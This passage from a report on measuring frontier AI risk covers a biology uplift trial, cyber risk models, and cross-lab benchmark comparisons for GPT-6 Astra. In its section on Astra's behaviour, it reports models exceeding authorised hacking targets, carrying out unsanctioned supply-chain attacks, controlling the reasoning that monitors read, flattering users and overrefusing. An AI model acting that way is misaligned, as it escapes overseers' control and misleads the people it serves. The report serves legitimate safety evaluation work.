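With the designers' assumed rates, the trial needed 72 people per group, close to the 75 they chose. To detect a doubling from 6.6%, it would have needed about 350 per group, or about 700 in total.

### Evidence from the individual tasks

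The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it, which was a significant difference. The AI group also completed this task about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately and did not adjust for the number of tests. If AI made no difference to any of them and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%.

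The team also split four of the tasks into 22 steps. On 21 of them, the share of people who completed the step was larger in the AI group than in the other group. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people worked through the steps, and those who failed an early one usually couldn't reach the later ones.

Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues added an unplanned analysis. They fitted a Bayesian model to all five tasks together, assuming that the effects of AI on different tasks are related. Results from the easier tasks, where many people succeeded, therefore help to estimate the effect on the harder ones. They estimated that AI access multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of any benefit.

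That ratio can't apply to every task. In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, 78% of the internet group succeeded at the warm-up task, so AI could have raised success there by a factor of 1.3 at most. The estimate also depends on how similar the effects on different tasks are, and five tasks provide little evidence about that. Mid-2025 models most likely gave modest help, and the data make a large effect on a typical task improbable.

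### The price of a realistic test

The choice of participants determines which threat a trial measures. Hong and colleagues chose beginners because developers and governments worry that AI could give many more people access to dangerous skills. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with some training may gain more from AI than beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and recognise bad answers. In the cell culture task, Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed the effect of AI, but their participants differed little in experience.

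The 6% completion rate is not an estimate of anyone's chance of making a dangerous virus, because the tasks were stand-ins that could bias the result in either direction. Participants had an equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one continuous project, so a real attempt would be harder. But a determined person could take longer than eight weeks or practise with the models for months.

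Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, describes the practical obstacles in a post for METR (2026). The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 700 people would cost nearly $9 million, though probably less because many costs are fixed. He considers money a smaller obstacle than staff, since the trial occupied four people for more than a year. He estimates that two sets of biology questions, the Virology Capabilities Test and LAB-Bench, cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million respectively. Developers can rerun question sets on each new model, but models now often outperform experts on them within months.

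Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session. By then the time horizon of the leading model was about six times that of o3, one of the models in the trial. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

Righetti therefore proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the faster tests used for each release are still informative. This would work only if developers can tighten safeguards when a trial finds more uplift than expected. A company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, can't recall them. Trials with expert teams would be harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no easy way to define success at new research.

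### Why cheaper tests gave a different answer

Question sets had suggested a much larger effect. By early 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio also used question sets to measure uplift, by having people complete eight sets of computer-based biology tasks with and without AI. Beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87) as beginners with only the internet. On several sets, beginners with AI also beat trained experts.

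The lower end of that interval is almost the same as the upper end of the laboratory trial's estimate for a typical task. Both ratios can be correct, because the first measures accuracy on questions and the second measures completion of physical work. Using the first to forecast the second would therefore be a mistake.

Developers' own uplift studies mostly fall between question sets and laboratory work. Participants typically write a plan or protocol, and experts grade it. OpenAI ran such a study in 2024 with 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students and found no significant effect. In a 2026 study by Anthropic, plans by PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 with Claude Mythos Preview and 0.37 with the internet alone, though the graders considered none of the plans fully workable. These studies are faster than a laboratory trial, but companies are testing their own products, and they don't test whether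 the plans would work.

Several developers released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, according to the International AI Safety Report by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). The laboratory trial did not rule out such help either, since its main result is compatible with a doubling of the success rate.

Hong and colleagues offer two main explanations for why results on question sets differ from results in the laboratory. First, experts write the questions in technical language and include the details that matter, whereas beginners may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Second, beginners may not use all of a model's abilities. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failed experiment. But people who uploaded more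 images or used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, so heavier use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

Some skills may also be easier to learn by watching than by reading. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The AI group's belief that the models were helping fell between the second and eighth weeks, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

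Rodriguez, Mak and Admans point to a simpler cause in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*: the models often gave wrong advice. SecureBio and the research institute RAND published this reanalysis in November 2026. It covers a planning step in one task that participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis credited 56 people in the AI group with getting the step right. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded from the participants' laboratory notebooks that only 29 had used a workable plan in their last attempt. Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29.

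If the notebooks are accurate, lack of manual skill explains less of the failure than it first seemed to. The 41% may overstate how easy the physical work was, because people who planned correctly were probably more capable in other ways. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and perform better on badly written prompts. The researchers expect that a new trial could find more uplift.

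Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of that kind with 2026 models. Recent benchmarks are instead designed to be more like laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks based on raw data from routine experiments, because charts selected for scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of real results. In *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), a benchmark from the company Gamow Labs that is unrelated to LAB-Bench, AI agents were given the records available at 20 real decision points and had to choose the next experiment. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the grading criteria. Both benchmarks test models working alone, so they do not measure uplift.

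## From test scores to estimates of harm: quantitative risk models

The biology trial estimated success rates, but a risk model also needs the number of attempts and the damage per success, which no such trial can measure. Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem. They could not learn the chance of a meltdown by counting meltdowns, so they divided the accident into smaller failures, measured or estimated the rate of each, and combined the rates. This method is called probabilistic risk assessment.

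### Fault trees and event trees

According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a paper based on a workshop of 22 experts, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees.

An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a loss of coolant, and branches at each safety system depending on whether it works. In an invented example, a coolant pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the main pump fails in 1 of 100 breaks, and the backup fails in 1 of 10 cases where the main pump has failed. The chance of core damage is then 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10, or one in a million per year.

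A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes. If several independent causes must all occur, their probabilities multiply. If either of two causes is enough, the formula is:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

A backup pump that fails if either its motor (5%) or its power supply (5%) fails therefore has a failure rate of 9.75%, close to the 1 in 10 above.

Both techniques require a list of what can go wrong. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) explains why nobody can write a complete list for AI. A power grid consists of generators, transformers and breakers with known failure rates, but engineers can't divide a language model into parts like these. General-purpose systems also operate in situations their developers did not foresee, and may pursue an objective in ways nobody anticipated. Failures missing from the list add nothing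 to the total, so the estimate is too low.

Wisakanto and colleagues replace the list of parts with a catalogue of a system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its tools and access let it do, and the areas of society it could affect. Assessors trace paths from these features to possible harms, and from harms back to the features that would enable them. They assign each risk a likelihood band and a severity band, and record their evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

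The bands are deliberately wide, each spanning, for example, a factor of ten. If a harm has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year and would cost between $10 million and $100 million, the expected loss is between $10,000 and $1 million per year. A range that wide can separate large risks from small ones, but it can't show whether a safeguard has halved a risk.

### SaferAI's scenario models

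The nonprofit SaferAI and its collaborators attempt finer estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes their general method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each scenario they estimate:

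expected loss per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They divide the chance of success into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and assume that an attack succeeds only if every step does. Small gains at each step therefore compound. With six steps that each succeed 80% of the time, 26% of attacks succeed. If AI raises every step to 90%, the figure roughly doubles, to 53%.

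The team first estimates each factor without AI, using crime data, case studies and expert review. To connect the factors to benchmark scores, it takes Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities, and ranks the tasks in each by difficulty. Experts then estimate what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system that could complete a given task and all the easier ones.

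This is expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting expert judgements, and is unrelated to eliciting a model's best performance. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They worked on one scenario, in which a criminal group breaks into a small company's network, steals and encrypts its data, and demands a ransom. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert made 50 estimates. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. After a moderated discussion, the experts made all their estimates again.

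Because this takes weeks or months, the team used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the other eight scenarios. The model played five invented experts with different backgrounds, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values. The team combined the estimates using Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor from one expert's ranges and multiplies them. The results form a distribution of possible losses.

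### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented. The last column shows how much extra loss AI causes when one factor varies across its range and the others stay at their best guesses.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI, best guess | With AI, range | Extra loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 200 | 100–1,000 | $25m–$430m |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 25 | 20–30 | $52m–$88m |
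| Chance of success | 2% | 3% | 2.5–3.5% | $55m–$85m |
| Loss per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | $500,000–$700,000 | $55m–$85m |

Without AI, 40 of 2,000 attempts succeed each year, causing $20 million in losses. With AI, the best guesses are 5,000 attempts, 150 successes and $90 million in losses, so AI adds an estimated $70 million a year.

The number of groups has a tenfold range, while the others vary by a factor of 1.4 or 1.5. If the errors are independent, the ranges combine roughly as follows:

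√((ln 10)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 1.4)² + (ln 1.4)²) ≈ 2.39, and e^2.39 ≈ 10.9

The total loss with AI is therefore uncertain by a factor of about 11. Learning the exact chance of success would reduce that factor only to 10.6. A hacking benchmark mainly helps estimate the chance of success, so even a perfect one would barely narrow the estimate of total loss. Research on how many criminals would take up the technology would narrow it far more.

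Murray and colleagues found that experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. In their nine risk models, however, all four factors contributed similarly to the uncertainty.

### What the nine risk models found

In seven of the nine scenarios, AI systems available in autumn 2025 increased expected losses. In all nine, estimated losses were higher with a hypothetical system that could complete every task in both benchmarks than with the 2025 systems. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

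The largest increase at 2025 capabilities was in phishing by amateurs, but neither benchmark is about phishing. The simulated experts attributed the increase to AI's ability to personalise emails and collect information about targets. That estimate therefore seems to depend more on the language model's general knowledge than on the benchmark scores.

In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce losses. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetric than those estimated without AI, which lowered the averages, so at least part of the reduction is probably an artefact.

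The ransomware scenario for small companies is the only one with estimates from both humans and the language model. Their probability estimates differed by less than 6% on average, but the language model's estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because these estimates are multiplied together, the resulting estimates of the total increase in risk could differ more than tenfold. The language model also sometimes estimated less risk from a system that could complete harder tasks, even though such a system could by definition complete the easier ones too.

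Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders don't respond to it. These assumptions probably make the estimates too high. But the estimates also leave out attacks outside the nine scenarios, which would add to the total, so it is hard to tell whether they overstate or understate the overall risk from AI-assisted hacking.

### Bayesian networks for setting thresholds

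A developer deciding whether to release a model may care less about expected losses than about whether the risk has become unacceptable. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that company thresholds often rely on words such as "meaningful" or "significant". OpenAI's 2023 draft framework suggested that a model might be high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out key hacking tasks, but the company later dropped the number.

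Jackson and colleagues propose using a Bayesian network to calculate the probability that a risk has crossed a threshold. A Bayesian network is a diagram whose nodes are uncertain variables, each with a few possible states. Arrows show which variables influence others, and a table for each node gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of the variables that influence it. The final node might have the states "Low", "Medium", "High" and "Intolerable". SaferAI's risk models also take the form of Bayesian networks, but they follow particular attacks and estimate losses in dollars.

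The paper illustrates the idea with a network for phishing, in which the quality of AI-written text and the strength of email filters influence whether an employee opens a malicious email. A smaller version with invented numbers shows the calculation. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an AI system writes expert-level phishing emails and, independently, a 60% chance that a company has strong filters. The chance that an employee opens an email is:

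| | Strong filters | Weak filters |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level writing | 10% | 40% |
| Ordinary writing | 2% | 10% |

Averaging over the filters gives 22% for expert-level writing and 5.2% for ordinary writing. The overall chance is 0.3 × 22% + 0.7 × 5.2%, or about 10%.

Now suppose the system passes a test of phishing skill. If 90% of expert-level systems would pass it, and so would 20% of ordinary ones, Bayes' rule gives:

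P(expert-level | pass) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 66%

The chance that the employee opens the email rises to about 16%. Analysts can also calculate backwards from an opened email to its likely causes, or change one node at a time to see which defence would reduce the risk most.

The 90% and the 20% are hard to estimate. Evaluators rarely know how often a system without the real-world skill would pass their test. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that there is no standard method for turning evaluation results into probabilities, a step the approach depends on. They collect possible evidence for their phishing network, such as an experiment in which 54% of recipients clicked on links in emails from an automated AI system, compared with 12% for traditional phishing emails, but they don't estimate the probability of crossing a threshold.

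Larger networks also need far more probabilities. A node influenced by five others with four states each needs 4⁵, or 1,024, separate probability distributions. A standard network can't contain loops either, so it can't directly represent attackers and defenders who keep responding to each other. Even with good probabilities, society, rather than statisticians, still has to decide how much risk is intolerable.

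### Open questions from the workshop

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* compares SaferAI's method with the threshold networks. Developers of both methods and of the banded approach helped write the paper, so it is not an outside review. Even so, it leaves most of the basic design choices open.

Most current risk models treat their factors as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Accounting for such links takes much more work as factors are added, because five factors form 10 pairs and ten form 45. Participants doubted that more detail was worthwhile when the data are so poor. Many favoured using several risk models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. If two models give different estimates of total losses but rank the same safeguard first, the ranking may still be useful. Their agreement is weaker evidence,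 however, if both rely on the same benchmarks and experts.

Participants also disagreed about who should provide the estimates. Few people know both AI and the relevant field well. Skilled forecasters are easier to find, but it is unclear whether they can judge how a particular AI capability affects one step of a cyberattack. Simulating experts with language models costs little, but using language models to estimate the risks of language models is circular, and a model might eventually slant its answers.

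### Checking estimates of rare harms

Insurers can compare their flood estimates with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models are meant to anticipate have not happened. Their absence provides little information about which estimates are accurate. Suppose one model puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% per year and another puts it at 0.01%. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is 59% under the first model and 99.95% under the second. Five such years would therefore favour the second model by a factor of only 1.7, although the estimates differ by a factor of 1,000.

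Analysts can check parts of a risk model instead. If a trial measures how much AI helps novice hackers with a task, they can compare the result with the value the experts assumed. They can also vary each input to see whether the conclusions change, or ask a second group of experts to see whether the same factors still matter most. These last two checks can reveal a fragile risk model, but a model that passes both may still be wrong.

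Jackson and colleagues also suggest testing whether a network would have predicted later incidents from earlier data. One candidate is the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which they say AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical operations. A single incident is weak evidence, especially when the analysts already know about it. More common attacks would provide more data, but sources differ widely on how much damage they do, and databases of software vulnerabilities usually don't record whether AI was involved. As AI becomes part of ordinary hacking, it will also become harder to observe what attackers achieve without it.

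### The dispute over false precision

Some experts think that putting numbers on these risks does more harm than good. A loss of "$90 million" looks like a measurement, even if it comes from multiplying four guesses. Sceptics at the workshop warned that detailed risk models could give a false sense of accuracy. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends relying mainly on capability thresholds instead of risk thresholds, and agreeing on them before testing begins. In its example, a system reaches the threshold if 10% of its attempts produce code that can spread through a network and cause damage. Evaluators can check that directly, without estimating how many criminals would use it.

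Defenders of quantification reply that setting a capability threshold also involves a judgement about risk, since someone has to decide why 10% is dangerous and 5% is not. Jackson and colleagues argue that probability distributions avoid the overconfidence of single numbers. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but argue that publishing them lets experts see exactly where they disagree. Two experts who both call a risk "moderate" may not notice that one expects ten times as many attackers as the other.

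The argument about disagreement is convincing, but the distributions are reliable only if experts judge their own uncertainty well. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts whose best guesses were far from the group's average also gave wider ranges. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, so some were probably overconfident. For now, the estimates are more useful for comparing safeguards and deciding what to study next than for showing that a model is safe enough to release.

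### What the rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already tells companies that sign it to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. According to Jackson and colleagues, the code doesn't define these methods, and there is no consensus on what they are. One company could submit a report card with broad bands and another a simulation of dollar losses, and a regulator would have no common scale for comparing them. California's SB 53 sets the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but it doesn't specify how likely one must be to count as an unacceptable risk.

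Some workshop participants wanted developers to build the basic risk models and outside evaluators to challenge them, and thought no organisation should both advise a developer and audit it. They supported publishing general findings while restricting details that could help attackers, and suggested legal protection for companies that disclose a danger before they have a fix. They also discussed having a body like the IPCC combine results from different risk models.

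Participants did not settle how often to update the estimates, but generally agreed that important new evidence, such as a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack, should prompt a revision. SaferAI's human experts needed weeks or months for a single scenario, so frequent revisions would require using many more experts or relying more on simulated ones.

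## Comparing results across companies: the case of GPT-6 Astra

Test scores look easier to compare than risk models because companies report results on benchmarks with the same names. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a good case for checking this because several organisations measured it within about a month. OpenAI published its own scores in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. ARC Prize, the foundation behind a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3, reported the model's results on those games in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that reruns public benchmarks, tested the model's coding.

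| Test | Who ran it | Astra's score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize | 62.7% | Standard harness, maximum reasoning effort |
| ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize | 99.9% | Provider Adapter harness, high reasoning effort |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | OpenAI | 57.9% | Best score at any effort level |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Artificial Analysis | 56% | Codex, OpenAI's coding software |
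| DeepSWE (software engineering) | OpenAI | 74.1% | Best score at any effort level |
| DeepSWE | Artificial Analysis | 68% | Codex |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a desktop computer) | OpenAI | 72.6% | Offline tasks only, partial credit |

### What the harness lets a model remember

In ARC-AGI-3, a player has to work out the rules and the goal of an unfamiliar game without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize published both of its results for Astra on the same day.

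The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes its effect on GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

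The Provider Adapter harness gives Astra the same two features. The difference they make depends heavily on how much reasoning the tester allows:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Going from low to maximum effort adds 45 points on the Standard harness but less than one on the Provider Adapter, where scores are already near the ceiling. So an analyst can't convert one harness's scores into the other's by adding a constant.

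OpenAI's launch table lists Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a footnote about Astra's harness. Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra's score in the table is nearly 13 times Sol's, but the ratio is about 8 when both models use the Standard harness. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the table's comparison spread widely, and TNW's own launch coverage repeated it without the caveat about the harness.

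ARC Prize now plans to publish both kinds of result, clearly labelled, because they serve different purposes. A shared harness is better for ranking models. A developer deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold needs the higher figure, since people who misuse the model will use whatever software works best. The shared harness also handicaps OpenAI's models more than it would a model trained to rely on notes, because OpenAI trains its models to build on their earlier reasoning, which the harness discards.

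### Companies score their own models higher

Astra's predecessors had already exposed the problem on Terminal-Bench 2.1. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) sets OpenAI's figures beside those from Anthropic, which used a simple harness called mini-SWE-agent:

| Model | OpenAI's figure | Anthropic's figure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 88.0% | about 81% |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 84.3% | 88.0% |
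| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 78.9% | 82.7% |

GPT-5.5 leads Mythos 5 by 3.7 points in OpenAI's figures and trails it by about 7 points in Anthropic's. Each company knows how to get the best results from its own models, and the choice of harness may explain the whole reversal, even if neither company made a mistake.

Scores also change between versions of a benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 37.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. According to an Artificial Analysis announcement reprinted in The Code, the 4.0 update changed the time and computing allowances and improved the instructions and checks. At the same time, Artificial Analysis switched the harness for the combined index it uses to rank models from Terminus 2 to mini-SWE-agent. In OpenAI's table, Astra is 4.5 points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on version 4.1.1 of that index. Artificial Analysis reports that both models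 score 53 on version 4.3.

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, OpenAI and Artificial Analysis report scores within two points of each other for both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. On DeepSWE, they disagree about which model scores higher. OpenAI gives Astra 74.1% and Sol 72.7%, while Artificial Analysis gives Astra 68% and Sol 72%.

OpenAI's practice of reporting the best score at any effort level may contribute. Suppose a model has the same true ability at six effort levels, and each score has an independent standard error of 4 points. The highest of the six scores will then exceed the true score by about 5 points on average (1.27 × 4). The real bias is probably smaller, because the model answers the same questions at every effort level, so the errors in its scores are correlated.

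These differences are large compared with the gaps between leading models. On a later leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra 64.1%. The three scores span 3.1 points, less than half the difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores for GPT-5.5.

### Partial credit, repeated attempts and limits

Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 includes partial credit. If a task has ten checkpoints and the model passes eight, it earns 0.8 with partial credit and 0 under all-or-nothing scoring. Each fully completed task contributes a whole point, so the share of tasks that Astra completed can't exceed 72.6%. It could be far lower, even zero if Astra left every task partly unfinished.

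OpenAI also restricted the test to tasks that work without internet access. It reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2% on the same tasks under the benchmark's official settings. Anthropic had modified both the tasks and the grading in its own report on Fable 5.1, so its OSWorld figures come from yet another version of the test.

Hacking benchmarks differ in the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, gives Astra 100% on ExploitBench, which awards points for intermediate steps and combines the model's achievements over five attempts. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, which counts only complete break-ins through the intended flaw. The two benchmarks also use different tasks, so scoring explains only part of the gap.

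OpenAI suspected that Astra had memorized some of ExploitBench's older flaws, so it built a private set of 20 recent ones. On that set, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, a ratio of about 7. But Sol often hit the benchmark's 300-turn limit. In a similar test where it hit the limit less often, Sol scored 11.5%, which reduces the ratio to 3.4.

More attempts raise scores by an amount that is hard to predict. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt. If its attempts were independent and all the tasks equally hard, its success rate over four attempts would be:

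1 − (1 − 0.559)⁴ ≈ 96%

The actual figure was 68.7%, because the model kept failing the same difficult tasks. A reader who has only a company's four-attempt score therefore can't calculate its single-attempt score to compare with a rival's.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that raising limits on computing time changes how capable AI agents appear, the difficulty of the tasks they solve, and how fast the best systems seem to improve.

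### Disagreement about how Astra behaves

Capability tests at least agree that Astra is stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol. Tests of the models' tendencies disagree about which of them is safer.

OpenAI calls Astra its most aligned model, meaning the one that best follows people's intentions. Part of its evidence comes from a test that gives models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and the chance to attack the surrounding computer systems instead of solving them. The launch announcement reports that Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in none. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published two days earlier, gives 56% for Sol.

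AISI used a different simulation and reported on 28 September that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the real target will later install. Both findings can be correct, because a model that avoids one kind of forbidden shortcut may still take another. By then OpenAI had added a warning to the system card that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model behaves reliably in other settings.

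Before the release, AISI also tested whether Astra could control the content of its written reasoning, which matters because developers read that reasoning to detect misbehaviour. According to the OpenAI system card, Astra followed AISI's instructions about its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. OpenAI's own test gave 60.9% for Astra and 16.1% for Sol, but these figures apply only to reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, and longer reasoning is harder to control. The percentages differ between the two tests, but both show a large increase from Sol to Astra, and that increase is more useful than the percentages to anyone combining the results.

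### Where companies draw their lines

OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical" levels. Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 cover chemical and biological weapons, so their counterparts are OpenAI's biological levels, not its hacking levels. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The table paraphrases each company's definitions, using Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework for its thresholds.

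| Threshold | Harm | Assumed actor | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI cyber, High | Hacking operations on a larger scale | Not specified | Existing bottlenecks to such operations |
| OpenAI cyber, Critical | New exploits for many well-protected critical systems, or new kinds of complete attack | The model, with little or no human help | None |
| OpenAI biological, High | Known severe threats | Novices | Meaningful help |
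| OpenAI biological, Critical | A highly dangerous new threat, or the full engineering process without people | An expert, or the model alone | Help to an expert, or none |
| Anthropic CB-1 | Known types of weapon that could cause a catastrophe | People with basic technical training | Significant help |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes | Expert-backed teams with moderate resources | Significant help |
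| Google DeepMind, cyber | High-impact attacks that add severe expected harm | Not specified | Harm expected without the model |
| Google DeepMind, biological | Weapons that add severe expected harm | Actors with low to medium resources | Harm expected without the model |

A model could easily reach one company's threshold but not another's. A system that can run laboratory equipment and produce a known dangerous virus without human help would meet OpenAI's Critical definition, but it would not meet CB-2 if the virus is no worse than those behind past pandemics. A model that helps thousands of ordinary criminals send convincing phishing emails might add enough expected harm to reach Google DeepMind's cyber level without finding a new software flaw. A model that finds many new flaws would reach OpenAI's Critical level even if defenders fixed them before anyone was harmed.

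None of these definitions specifies a test score, so companies have to decide what counts as evidence. OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical cyber level, partly because of tests in which its experts supervised the model but gave it no ideas. Astra had web access and could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. After 29 hours, it broke into a version of a browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and after another 12 hours it broke into the official release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

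The security company Irregular tested Astra without public internet access. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. A company with only Irregular's results might reasonably have kept Astra at High. OpenAI's definition requires exploits in "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI describes successes against one browser and one operating system. OpenAI's decision was cautious, but another developer could apply the same definition and reach a different conclusion.

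In biology, the result depended partly on how OpenAI counted refusals. Astra declines many dangerous questions, which hides what it knows, so OpenAI also calculated scores that count every refusal as a correct answer:

| Test for the High level | OpenAI's threshold | Refusals count as wrong | Refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published lab methods) | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
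| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished lab methods) | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes two of the four tests by its raw scores and three after the adjustment. SecureBio, which wrote the virology questions, uses a third method, which leaves out refused questions. OpenAI's two virology figures imply that Astra refused about 7.3% of the questions, so SecureBio's method would raise OpenAI's result from 55.8% to about 60% (55.8 / 0.927). SecureBio's own run of the test gave 57.8%.

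OpenAI based three of the thresholds on scores near the 80th percentile of human experts. The threshold for tacit knowledge is the score experts would get if they answered each question by vote. Passing a test can therefore mean outscoring most individual experts or the experts as a group.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In mid-2025 the two companies tried a more direct comparison. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, and each relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. They published the results in August.

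On factual questions without web access, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less and gave more false answers. Which behaviour looks safer depends on the penalty for a refusal. The Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions over a conflicting user request, but o3 and o4-mini were better at resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards. Anthropic found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models in most respects, whereas GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with simulated misuse. Every model except o3 had some tendency to flatter users or agree with them too easily.

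Both companies warned against treating the results as exact comparisons. Each knew its own models better and had designed its tests around them, and many of the scenarios were artificial. The exercise was still valuable because each company had a reason to look for faults that the other might have missed. All the models are now obsolete, so the results are no longer useful for judging current risk.

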